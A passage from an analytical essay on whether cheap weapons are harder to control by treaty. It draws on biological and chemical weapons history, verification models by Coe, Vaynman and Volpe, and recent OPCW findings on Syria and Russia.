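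The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and broke the convention almost at once. By the mid-1970s it was building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk. *The Biological Warfare Threat*, a chapter in a US military medical textbook, reports that Moscow admitted the outbreak but blamed contaminated meat and called American suspicions slander. In the Frontline television interview *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, Meselson recalled that investigators had no conclusive evidence at the time. The cause became known only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The anthrax had escaped from a biological weapons facility, as Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts. The Heritage Foundation's fact sheet *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* puts the death toll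 at 66.

Cheapness made this breach easier to hide, but it was only one of the causes. The UN experts had pointed out that a country could adapt its vaccine, pharmaceutical and fermentation plants to grow biological agents, and inspectors are less likely to notice a small, cheap plant. But Biopreparat was huge, and it stayed secret for years because Soviet society was closed. The Soviet Union was also a nuclear superpower, not one of the poor states Meselson had worried about, and its leaders evidently did not share his view that such weapons were useless to a nuclear power.

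The convention survived the Soviet breach partly because the United States lost little by it. Nixon had given up the American weapons before there was a treaty, without asking for anything in return, and the United States did not resume production when it learned of the breach.

Treaty members later tried to add inspections. Meselson, who joined an American delegation to the talks, blames their failure largely on the trade association for US drug companies, which assumed that its members would object to visits. The head of the drug company Merck told him over lunch that the firm would welcome inspections, since its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories, not its factories. But the United States had abandoned the negotiations in 2001, before that conversation. Governments have made little progress since. At a December 2024 meeting, Russia blocked consensus on scientific advice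 and on help with carrying out the treaty, according to an account on Portside, a website that republishes political journalism.

Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is worth having, for a reason he heard from a former Soviet negotiator. A committee usually decides whether to start a secret weapons programme, and a treaty lets someone from the foreign ministry ask what will happen when other governments find out. Heads of state need other leaders to believe them. Meselson's example is Eisenhower, whose hopes of ending the Cold War collapsed after he gave Khrushchev a false story about the U-2 spy plane in 1960. The Soviet government's conduct shows that the foreign ministry can lose this argument, or may never get to make it.

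Even so, few states seem to have built biological weapons, which U Thant had warned almost every country could make. The Heritage Foundation counted a dozen countries with offensive programmes, probably too many, since it included Iraq, where inspectors found no biological stockpile after the 2003 invasion. The convention may deserve some of the credit, but other governments may also have shared the American services' doubts about the weapons' military value. Meselson said in the interview that the limiting step in their spread is the decision to have them, because a government that wants crude ones needs little money or skill.

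## The argument that other properties matter more than cost

Several scholars doubt that price explains much about arms control. It does not explain, for example, why Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas. These scholars look instead at how useful a weapon is, what injuries it causes, how closely it resembles civilian goods, and what inspectors would learn while checking on it. In their view, a cheap weapon is hard to restrain only if it is also useful or easy to disguise.

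### Fourteen factors, none of them price

The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof each studied the history of weapons regulation to find what makes it succeed, and Scharre and Lamberth summarise both lists. Watts names six criteria. States resist limits on highly effective weapons and on weapons they already deploy widely. They seldom ban weapons whose wounds military hospitals know how to treat. Notoriety makes regulation easier, because campaigners and the public put pressure on governments. Novelty has a mixed record, since states tried to regulate bombing from the air when it was new but resisted limits on submarines. The last criterion is disruptiveness. Powerful states often try to suppress a weapon that threatens the existing order, and Meselson appealed to much the same motive, but Watts argues that these attempts rarely succeed.

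Crootof's eight factors concern bans only. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot confine its effects to combatants. It is less likely to succeed if the weapon has proved effective in war or if nothing else does the same job. A narrow ban with a clear line works best. An earlier rule on the same weapon helps, unless the technology has become more useful since. Public campaigns help but are not decisive. Crootof also considers how many states join, and which ones.

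Both scholars treat effectiveness as perhaps the most important influence, and neither lists cost. Watts's criterion of wide deployment comes closest, since an army can issue a cheap weapon to every soldier, but armed forces also depend on expensive aircraft and warships. Fourteen overlapping, unweighted factors can explain almost any outcome once it is known, so the lists are better for comparing two weapons than for predicting what states will do about a new one.

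### Wanting restraint and managing it

Scharre and Lamberth reduce the lists to two questions, whether states want restraint (desirability) and whether they could make it work (feasibility). In judging desirability, governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or the social order. Feasibility depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, whether armed forces can obey the rule in practice, some means of seeing whether others obey it, and how many states have to take part.

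In this scheme, diffusion affects the feasibility of restraint through the number of states, which is one of four conditions. Cheapness can also make restraint more desirable, because a weapon that lets commoners kill knights, or poor states threaten rich ones, disturbs the established order and gives the powerful a reason to want it gone. The scheme therefore allows for both the pessimists' argument and Meselson's, and does not settle which effect is stronger.

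Military value usually outweighs a weapon's other properties. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon does what they do. The German saw-backed bayonet of the First World War had a serrated edge meant for cutting wood, but it reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after hearing that British and French troops would torture and kill any prisoner found with one. Although the bayonet was cheap and every infantryman could carry one, Germany gave it up without a treaty, because it added little in battle and the enemy could retaliate.

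The early rules that confined submarines and bombers to certain targets failed for a different reason, which is that crews in wartime could not follow them without losing much of the weapon's value. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans hold better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances, and suggest that a total ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked. This seems optimistic, since they also report that delegates considered banning submarines in 1899 and again at the Washington conference of 1921–22, and that no such ban ever took effect.

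Their appendix, which covers more than forty attempts at restraint from antiquity onwards, also contains evidence that the number of powers matters even for costly weapons. It lists three agreements that collapsed "in multipolar world": the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and tank armies had all remained expensive, but more powers had come to matter. This explanation is open to dispute, since the United States justified leaving the INF Treaty in 2019 by citing a Russian violation.

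### When inspection is itself a danger

Most of these factors concern the weapon, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) concentrate on verification in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, and ask why states do not simply inspect one another. They note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, much of it to hold positions in disputes that rivals could have settled by bargaining. Agreements are usually said to be rare because each side fears the other will cheat, but this fear is not a sufficient explanation, since a state can remove it by letting its rival inspect wherever it likes.

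Their model has two states. A wants assurance that B is not arming. In each period B can pay a cost *k* for an attempt to acquire a new weapon, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability *τ*. Both states value the future slightly less than the present, by a factor *δ*. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and the two go back to an arms race or a war, which destroys value of *S* that they would otherwise have shared. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under that punishment. B keeps the deal only if

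*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the most that A can withhold from B as punishment, multiplied by the chance that A learns of the cheating. A always learns of a successful attempt, because B then has the weapon and wants A to know it. The right side is what the attempt is worth to B.

Cost matters here because a deal needs more monitoring as *k*, the price of a whole attempt to arm, falls. With illustrative values of *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 1 and *G* = 5, A has to notice half of the failed attempts for the deal to hold if an attempt costs 0.36. If the cost falls by four-fifths, to 0.072, A has to notice nine in ten, and if an attempt is free, A has to notice them all. Since *k* covers a whole attempt, it resembles entry cost more than unit cost. Coe and Vaynman put more stress on speed and impact than on cost. A must watch more closely the faster B can arm and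 the more the new weapon would change the balance of power.

If A's satellites and spies cannot see enough, B has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where B's other forces are and how weak they are. If this would improve A's prospects in a war so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal, B refuses inspection. A deal is possible only if B can safely allow enough inspection to reassure A. If inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could keep opening up until A was satisfied. A low price is therefore an obstacle only when inspection endangers the inspected state.

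Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had none of the weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, though it intended to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who searched it for weapons would have learned how to reach him. He had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to organise his overthrow and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took his refusals as proof that he had something to hide.

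Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could watch in the shipyard, but failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian aircraft and conscripts could quickly be put to military use. Inspections might have made those limits possible, but the British Admiralty objected in 1932 that inspectors would discover stocks of war material so low that Britain's safety depended on keeping them secret. In the INF negotiations of the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had access to stealth technology and factory processes. The 1987 treaty became possible after the negotiators narrowed the inspections. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing anything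 about other missiles.

These cases make the mechanism credible, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure reflects the size of a few great-power contests. Apart from Iraq's chemical and biological programmes, none of the weapons in these cases was especially cheap.

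### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman later studied a much broader set of weapons with Tristan Volpe, of the US Naval Postgraduate School. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they observe that almost every technology is dual use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. They propose that two features of a technology matter.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether they come from different production lines, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

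Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe define it by the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, which is close to unit cost. Low marginal cost raises integration because people put a cheap technology to more uses. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector examining it learns about other things. An inspector counting battleships at a shipyard also sees the other ships, whereas one visiting a uranium plant learns little about tanks or aircraft.

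In this theory, cost matters because it affects the risk of disclosure. A cheap technology is everywhere, so a state that lets foreigners examine it also exposes much else. In the pessimists' account, by contrast, low cost lets more states acquire the technology and makes small workshops easier to hide.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every weapon or weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. They drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and general technologies, such as electricity. Nearly all of these would have been hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the evidence for the theory look stronger than it was. This left 24 technologies.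 Five changed character over time, so they split each of those into two periods, for a total of 29 episodes.

They then sorted the episodes into four groups by the two features. The table shows how many episodes in each group led to some kind of agreement.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology |
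| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, firearms after 1840, explosives |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology; hypersonic vehicles (no agreement) |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | 1 | Biological technology after 1953; cyber weapons (no agreement) |

The first group is the "permissive zone", where the technology itself puts few obstacles in the way of arms control. Long-range rockets entered it only around 1970. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had reported two years earlier that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military one, so the Americans asked to inspect both kinds of site. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By 1971 the two programmes looked different, with missiles in hardened silos and larger space launchers flying from well-known sites. In the Strategic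 Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

Coe and Vaynman had attributed the same change to improvements in spy satellites. Satellites did improve, and both explanations could be true, so it is unclear from this case how much each contributed. Vaynman and Volpe have some direct evidence, since the 1971 intelligence estimate mentions physical differences between the rockets. Neither explanation involves price, and both kinds of rocket remained expensive throughout.

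The sixteen episodes in the second row of the table form the "disclosure constraint" zone, where a state can recognise the weapons easily but would reveal a lot by admitting inspectors. In eight instances states relied on their own intelligence instead of cooperative monitoring. Otherwise they restricted the inspectors. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and INF inspections ended after a set period. In three episodes, those of airships, armed railcars and torpedoes, the victors in a war imposed the limits on the losers. Vaynman and Volpe treat these three as neutral evidence.

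In the "detection constraint" zone, military use of a technology is hard to tell from civilian use, but the technology is separate from others. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspections. States could accept them because inspectors would learn about little except nuclear technology. West German officials complained in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. Chemical weapons and the biological weapons of the early twentieth century are also in this zone, and states reached agreements on them too.

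The "dead zone" combines both problems. The clearest case is space technology after 1970. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989, without success, to limit weapons that could attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the problem but would create an unacceptable risk, because so much else depended on space systems. States also reached no agreement on cyber weapons, motor vehicles or recent drones. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. They suggest that states might do better to agree on behaviour that others can observe, although they would then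 discover a violation only after the damage was done.

### Reading the table against the cost rule

By the table's count, 17 of the 21 episodes involving highly integrated technologies led to an agreement, compared with 5 of the 8 others. Low cost is part of what makes a technology integrated, so if it made agreements less likely, highly integrated technologies should have had fewer of them. Whether military uses could easily be told apart from civilian ones made a far larger difference. All 18 episodes in which they could led to an agreement, compared with only 4 of the 11 others.

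Integration seems to matter only where recognition is already difficult. In those cases, 1 of 5 highly integrated technologies led to an agreement, compared with 3 of 6 that were less integrated. These groups are too small to provide strong evidence, since two more agreements among the highly integrated technologies would have given them the higher rate.

Some individual cases also go against the rule. Until the mid-nineteenth century, making a rifle required a specialised machine to cut the grooves and one of the best-paid craftsmen of the day to straighten the barrel. By the 1850s machine tools had made rifles cheap enough to equip whole armies, and states reached agreements on firearms only after that. Explosives cost little to make, and states have limited several weapons that contain them. Lasers can be cheap too. One "dazzler", a laser that temporarily blinds people or sensors, costs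 about $1,000 to $5,000, according to the online appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's study. In 1995 states agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Scharre and Lamberth count that ban as a success. Armies could accept it easily because they could keep their dazzlers.

Some expensive technologies, meanwhile, went without limits. The attempted freeze on early long-range rockets failed, though only two states had to agree. Hypersonic vehicles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to a target, which makes them hard to intercept. Few states can build them, yet Vaynman and Volpe found that by 2021 no government had taken up proposals to limit them. A ban on testing would be hard to design, since some tests resemble flights by reusable spacecraft. After reports in 2021 that China had put a hypersonic vehicle into orbit, Beijing said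 it had been testing a space vehicle.

This evidence counts against the level version of the cost rule, but less than it appears to. No government had tried to limit hypersonic vehicles, so their case shows a lack of interest and is weak evidence about whether an agreement would have been difficult. Vaynman and Volpe score it as neutral for that reason. They also score early rifles as neutral, because rifles had so little military use before 1840 that nobody had a reason to restrict them. The rifle therefore became cheap and important at about the same time, and the later agreements may owe more to its importance than to its price.

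### How much the scores can bear

The data set counts rules on use, export controls among suppliers and terms imposed on a defeated enemy as agreements, along with bans and numerical limits. Most of the firearms agreements, such as the Inter-American convention of 1997 and the UN protocol of 2001, deal with exports or the exchange of information and do not limit how many rifles a state may own. If only possession bans and numerical limits counted, cheap weapons would fare worse. The data set also records whether states reached an agreement and what monitoring it included, but not systematically whether they kept it, and the cost rule is about both reaching and keeping agreements.

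The theory is also easier to confirm in some zones than in others, because where it predicts "modest" prospects, either success or failure can fit. The failed missile freeze and the Non-Proliferation Treaty fall in the same zone, and both count as strong support. Vaynman and Volpe class 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support, one as moderate, five as neutral and none as evidence against the theory. The same team scored the technologies and interpreted the negotiations, and more than half of the episodes fall in one zone.

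The greatest difficulty for the cost rule is that the study does not measure cost separately. Under the codebook, researchers judge how much the range of uses and the marginal cost each matter for a technology, then give one overall score, high or low. A costly technology can therefore score as highly integrated. According to the appendix, air defences "are not cheap", but they score high because armed forces use them so widely. Space systems after 1970 also score high, although they were still costly in absolute terms. The comparison between the 21 highly integrated episodes and the other eight is thus mainly a comparison of how widespread the technologies are. Testing the effect of price alone would require scoring it separately, in money, and checking whether it still predicted anything once distinguishability was known.

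States can also partly choose how distinguishable a weapon is. Soviet and American missiles became easier to recognise when each side put them in silos for its own military reasons. Governments that wanted an agreement could deliberately make a weapon easier to distinguish, for example by keeping it at separate sites or giving it a visible feature that civilian versions lack.

A 2026 study suggests that politics can matter more than technology. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database. They found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nuclear plants and long-range missiles did not suddenly become harder to recognise between the two decades. Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier success to mutual trust at a time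 when both sides felt highly vulnerable. Vaynman and Volpe allow for such influences, since they claim only to isolate the effect of technology, all else being equal.

In the same count, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight, not even a duty to report or consult. The view that states need to see what their rivals are doing could still be right, because many states may have relied on their own intelligence. But some agreements without formal verification have lasted, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and a theory based on inspection does little to explain why.

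## Chemical weapons, cheap to make and widely banned

The conference that banned expanding bullets in 1899 also banned gas shells, but within sixteen years European armies were gassing one another. By the end of the twentieth century, though, nearly every state had promised to destroy its chemical weapons and let foreign inspectors into its chemical factories. This is hard to reconcile with the level version of the cost rule, but not with the trend version, because poison gas was already cheap when armies first used it.

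### What a chemical weapon costs

The poison is the cheap part of a chemical weapon. Water companies use chlorine to treat drinking water, and manufacturers use phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, to make plastics. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no civilian use and are harder to make, though most of the 1969 estimates put the cost of a nerve agent programme well below that of a nuclear one.

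A usable chemical arsenal costs much more than the poison alone. In 1975 the US Defense Department wanted to replace its nerve gas weapons with a type that was safer to store, and asked Congress for $8.8 million for a factory. Making enough of the new weapons would have cost about $1 billion over several years, and disposing of the old ones perhaps $750 million more. These sums were still modest for a country that spent more than $80 billion a year on defence.

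Chemical weapons also require spending on protection and training. An army that releases gas has to protect its own soldiers in case the wind changes, and an army that expects a gas attack also has to buy masks and suits. Using gas takes specialists too. As Vaynman and Volpe note, the main armies of the First World War each formed dedicated gas units, and chemical weapons stayed with specialists in the decades that followed.

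Chemical weapons are cheap per unit, but starting to produce them is expensive for anyone without a state's resources. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious sect that recruited university-trained chemists, spent roughly $30 million, by most estimates, on a plan to make sarin by the ton, but its plant never worked as intended. The sect killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and it killed more than a dozen and injured thousands on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In 2004, bombers killed about 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid for a small fraction of what Aum Shinrikyo had spent.

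### From gas shells to a full ban

The parties to the 1899 declaration agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. This wording did not cover shells that also scattered shrapnel, or gas released from containers that were not fired. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of chlorine cylinders and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Britain and France responded with gas, and before long all sides were firing shells that the declaration plainly covered.

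Armies might have broken the rule even if it had been better worded. Generals hoped gas would break the deadlock in the trenches, and a separate ban on poison in the Hague rules of 1907 did not stop them from using it. Gas did not break the deadlock. It caused more than a million casualties but only about 90,000 deaths, around 1 per cent of the war's military dead, partly because armies soon issued masks.

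After the war, 44 states negotiated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using chemical and biological weapons in war but not making or storing them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, or promised restraint only towards other parties, so in practice the protocol was a pledge not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify it until January 1975.

The pledge failed where the victim could not reply. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. But in the Second World War the European powers, all of which had large stocks, did not use gas against one another on the battlefield. (Germany did murder people with gas on an enormous scale in its extermination camps.)

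Negotiations for a complete ban began in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve stock until every capable state had joined. He also agreed to give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

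The convention bans the possession of chemical weapons. Each member declares its weapons and the plants that made them, then destroys both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, watch.

Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, apply to civilian industry. The first covers warfare agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. The second covers chemicals with legitimate uses in small quantities, and the third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if its holder intends it for a prohibited purpose, even if, like chlorine, it is on none of the lists. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

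Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites. A member that suspects an undeclared site can also demand a challenge inspection, which allows inspectors to go anywhere in the accused state at short notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. No member has ever demanded one. A government would look foolish if the inspectors it asked for found nothing, and the accused state might demand an inspection in return.

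According to Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, the Chemical Weapons Convention reached near-universal membership in only ten years. In 2025 it had 193 members, with only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling roughly 72,000 tonnes, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of that. The OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, announced in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) that members had finished destroying all declared stocks in July of that year. The United States finished last and spent roughly $40 billion, many times the 1975 estimate even after adjusting for inflation.

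### Why states gave up a cheap weapon

One reason so many states agreed to ban chemical weapons is that gas does little against soldiers who are ready for it. In the 1970s, American officials who wanted to keep nerve gas did not expect it to kill many Soviet troops, who had masks and protective clothing. They wanted it to make those troops fight in hot, clumsy suits, as Soviet gas would make American troops do. That advantage was real but small for a country with nuclear weapons and a large air force. Gas kept its appeal for governments whose enemies had no masks.

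Fear of retaliation in kind explains the use of gas in the Second World War well, since powers that had gas did not use it on one another but did use it on opponents that had none. It does not explain the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a ban on possession removes the means to retaliate in kind. States accepted the ban either because they could punish a gas attack with other weapons or because they had never had gas.

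A third explanation is stigma. The political scientist Richard Price has argued that the 1899 rule, made before anyone had used modern gas in battle, marked gas as an illegitimate weapon, and that its effects alone cannot explain this stigma. Syria and Russia have denied using chemical weapons rather than claiming a right to use them, which supports his argument. But a government trying to avoid punishment would also deny it. Stigma seems to have made the weapons embarrassing to use, which discourages governments from using them but does not always stop them.

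None of these reasons would have produced inspections without industry's help. The world's chemical plants now make goods worth $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year, and many of them could make a weapon after a few changes. Governments worried about trade secrets and about military sites unrelated to gas. The negotiators settled on "managed access", under which a host may lock up data and cover sensitive equipment but must still let the inspectors in. Chemical firms were already used to safety and environmental inspectors at home, and they helped write the procedures. The American drug makers' association, by contrast, opposed inspections when governments tried to add them to the ban on biological weapons.

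Vaynman and Volpe score chemical technology as low in integration because armies kept gas in specialised units, so they treat the convention as strong support for their theory. They acknowledge that the civilian industry is among the most integrated in the world. A score based on that industry would have put chemistry among the technologies with the worst prospects for agreement. Inspection may have been tolerable here more because of the procedures that governments and firms designed than because of any property of the chemicals.

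Saving money does little to explain why states banned chemical weapons. Gas was a small part of any great power's budget, and destroying its stockpile cost the United States far more than keeping it for a few more years would have. If governments restrained weapons mainly to save money, as they did with battleships, this treaty should have been one of the least attractive to them.

### Whether gas is a substitute for the bomb

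Chemical weapons have long been called "the poor man's atomic bomb". If that is accurate, their low cost should make the ban fragile, because states that cannot afford nuclear weapons would want to keep the cheap alternative. Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested the idea in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* with new data on which states had sought or held each kind of weapon.

They found that states which seek one kind of weapon tend to seek the others too. This suggests that demand comes from something such states share, perhaps a dangerous neighbour, and not from the low price of gas. They also found that states which acquire nuclear weapons lose interest in chemical and biological ones and sometimes give them up, which agrees with Nixon's reasoning about germs. So the bomb can replace gas, but states do not seem to choose gas in place of the bomb.

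Poor Toulabi disputes the data, which he treats as "threat inflation", and has compiled his own record of programmes from 1946 to 2010. The objection matters because false suspicions tend to fall on the same few countries. Many governments long suspected Libya of seeking nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but when it opened its programmes to British and American experts after 2003, they learned that it had never had a biological one. Counting such suspected programmes as real would make the three kinds of weapon look more closely linked than they are. Few scholars have checked, since research has mostly focused on nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi counted 127 articles with "nuclear" in the title in the journal *International Security* between 1974 and 2014, and five with "chemical".

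The finding about nuclear powers also has exceptions. Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but remain outside the convention. The finding cannot explain why some 180 states without nuclear weapons joined. Most of them had no chemical weapons and no plans to get any, so they gave up little.

### Who broke the rules, and what it cost them

The breaches since 1980 have more to do with impunity than with cheapness. Iraq gives the clearest comparison, because the same government used its chemical weapons against one enemy but not another. It had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but from 1983 it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, whose soldiers had poor protection and whose government could not retaliate on the same scale. In March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of its own citizens. UN investigators confirmed the attacks on Iran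 in 1984, and the Security Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions, at a time when several of its members were helping Iraq. In 1991 Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them against an American-led coalition that had masks and had threatened severe retaliation.

Syria shows that impunity can continue after a state joins the convention. In August 2013 government forces attacked Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, with sarin. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives a death toll of roughly 1,400. Syria joined the convention the next month to avoid American air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Other members destroyed the chemicals Syria declared, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production plants it listed.

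Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program. A joint UN and OPCW inquiry blamed the government for a sarin attack in April 2017 and for repeated chlorine attacks, and blamed the armed group Islamic State for using mustard gas, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Russia then vetoed the inquiry's renewal. Members of the convention responded by setting up a team inside the OPCW, where Russia has no veto, to identify attackers. The team was still working through the cases in January 2026, when its fifth report blamed the Syrian air force for an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. A helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine, injuring 35 named people, according to *Syria* (2026), a statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

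Syria did face some punishment. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. The penalties under the convention were light. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria ignored the deadline, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights.

OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes what inspectors have found since rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened sites that Syria had never declared. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports. The inspectors suspect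 more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Syria declared, and 19 of the 26 questions they have raised since 2014 remain open. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from one location near Aleppo before anyone could explain them.

These finds show a limit of verification, since inspectors could not locate the hidden weapons until the government that hid them had fallen. But the inspectors had known for twelve years that the declaration was incomplete, and had told every member. Better detection would have given other governments more detail about a breach they already knew of and were unable or unwilling to stop.

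By November 2026 the work in Syria was going better. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the hidden bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But the work's finances were less secure because the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, as Koblentz warned in October in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

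Russia is a more serious case, since it held the largest declared stockpile and is a permanent member of the Security Council. Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns CS, a common tear gas. OPCW (2025) found it in grenades from Ukrainian dugouts and in nearby soil, the second such finding in three months. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the inspectors did not say who had used it because their mandate was only to establish whether the grenades had been at the front. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other.

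In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, conducted with the OPCW's help, which blamed Russian troops for a 2024 attack. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, the OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy called a central piece of that evidence a fabrication. Ukraine's government says it has documented more than 14,000 cases of chemical munitions. That total comes from a party to the war, but the laboratory results leave little doubt that somebody has been using tear gas at the front.

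Britain also accuses Russia of using far rarer poisons against individuals. The British envoy's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (Rampling) cites a public inquiry that held Russia responsible for the death of Dawn Sturgess, who in 2018 handled a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok nerve agent. It also cites a finding by five European governments that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024 from epibatidine, a toxin. Russia denies both charges. Its main penalty at the OPCW came in November 2023, when members declined to re-elect it to the Executive Council.

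Cheapness does affect which poison a government picks. Chlorine was useful to Assad because Syria could still buy it for its waterworks after giving up its sarin ingredients, and any police force can supply tear gas. The ban on tear gas in war also covers only its use, since members may hold it for policing, and bans on use alone tend to be weaker than complete bans. But the assassins' poisons came from specialised laboratories, and their price can hardly have mattered to a state that wanted one person dead.

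Nearly all of the convention's members can buy chlorine and tear gas, but few face credible accusations of using either in war. This suggests that a low price alone does not cause breaches. Besides Syria and Russia, the main recent suspect is Sudan, whose government has yet to publish its own investigation. The states that did break the rules had protection that most members lack. Powerful states supported Iraq in the 1980s, and Russia's veto in the UN Security Council has protected both Syria and Russia itself.

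Impunity is only part of the explanation, since Russia has at least as much of it as Syria did, yet there is no good evidence that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers have masks, a nerve gas attack would bring Ukraine more foreign help, and Russia has plenty of explosives that serve the same purpose.

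## Why landmines were banned and small arms were not

Gas was a weapon for specialists, and most of the governments that renounced it had never owned any. Rifles and anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire, allow a stricter comparison. By the 1990s nearly every army in the world had both, and both were cheap and simple to use. Most states have since promised never to use or own anti-personnel mines, but no worldwide agreement limits how many rifles a state may hold. If a lower price made a weapon harder to ban, mines should have been harder to ban than rifles, because they were far cheaper.

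### What a mine and a rifle cost

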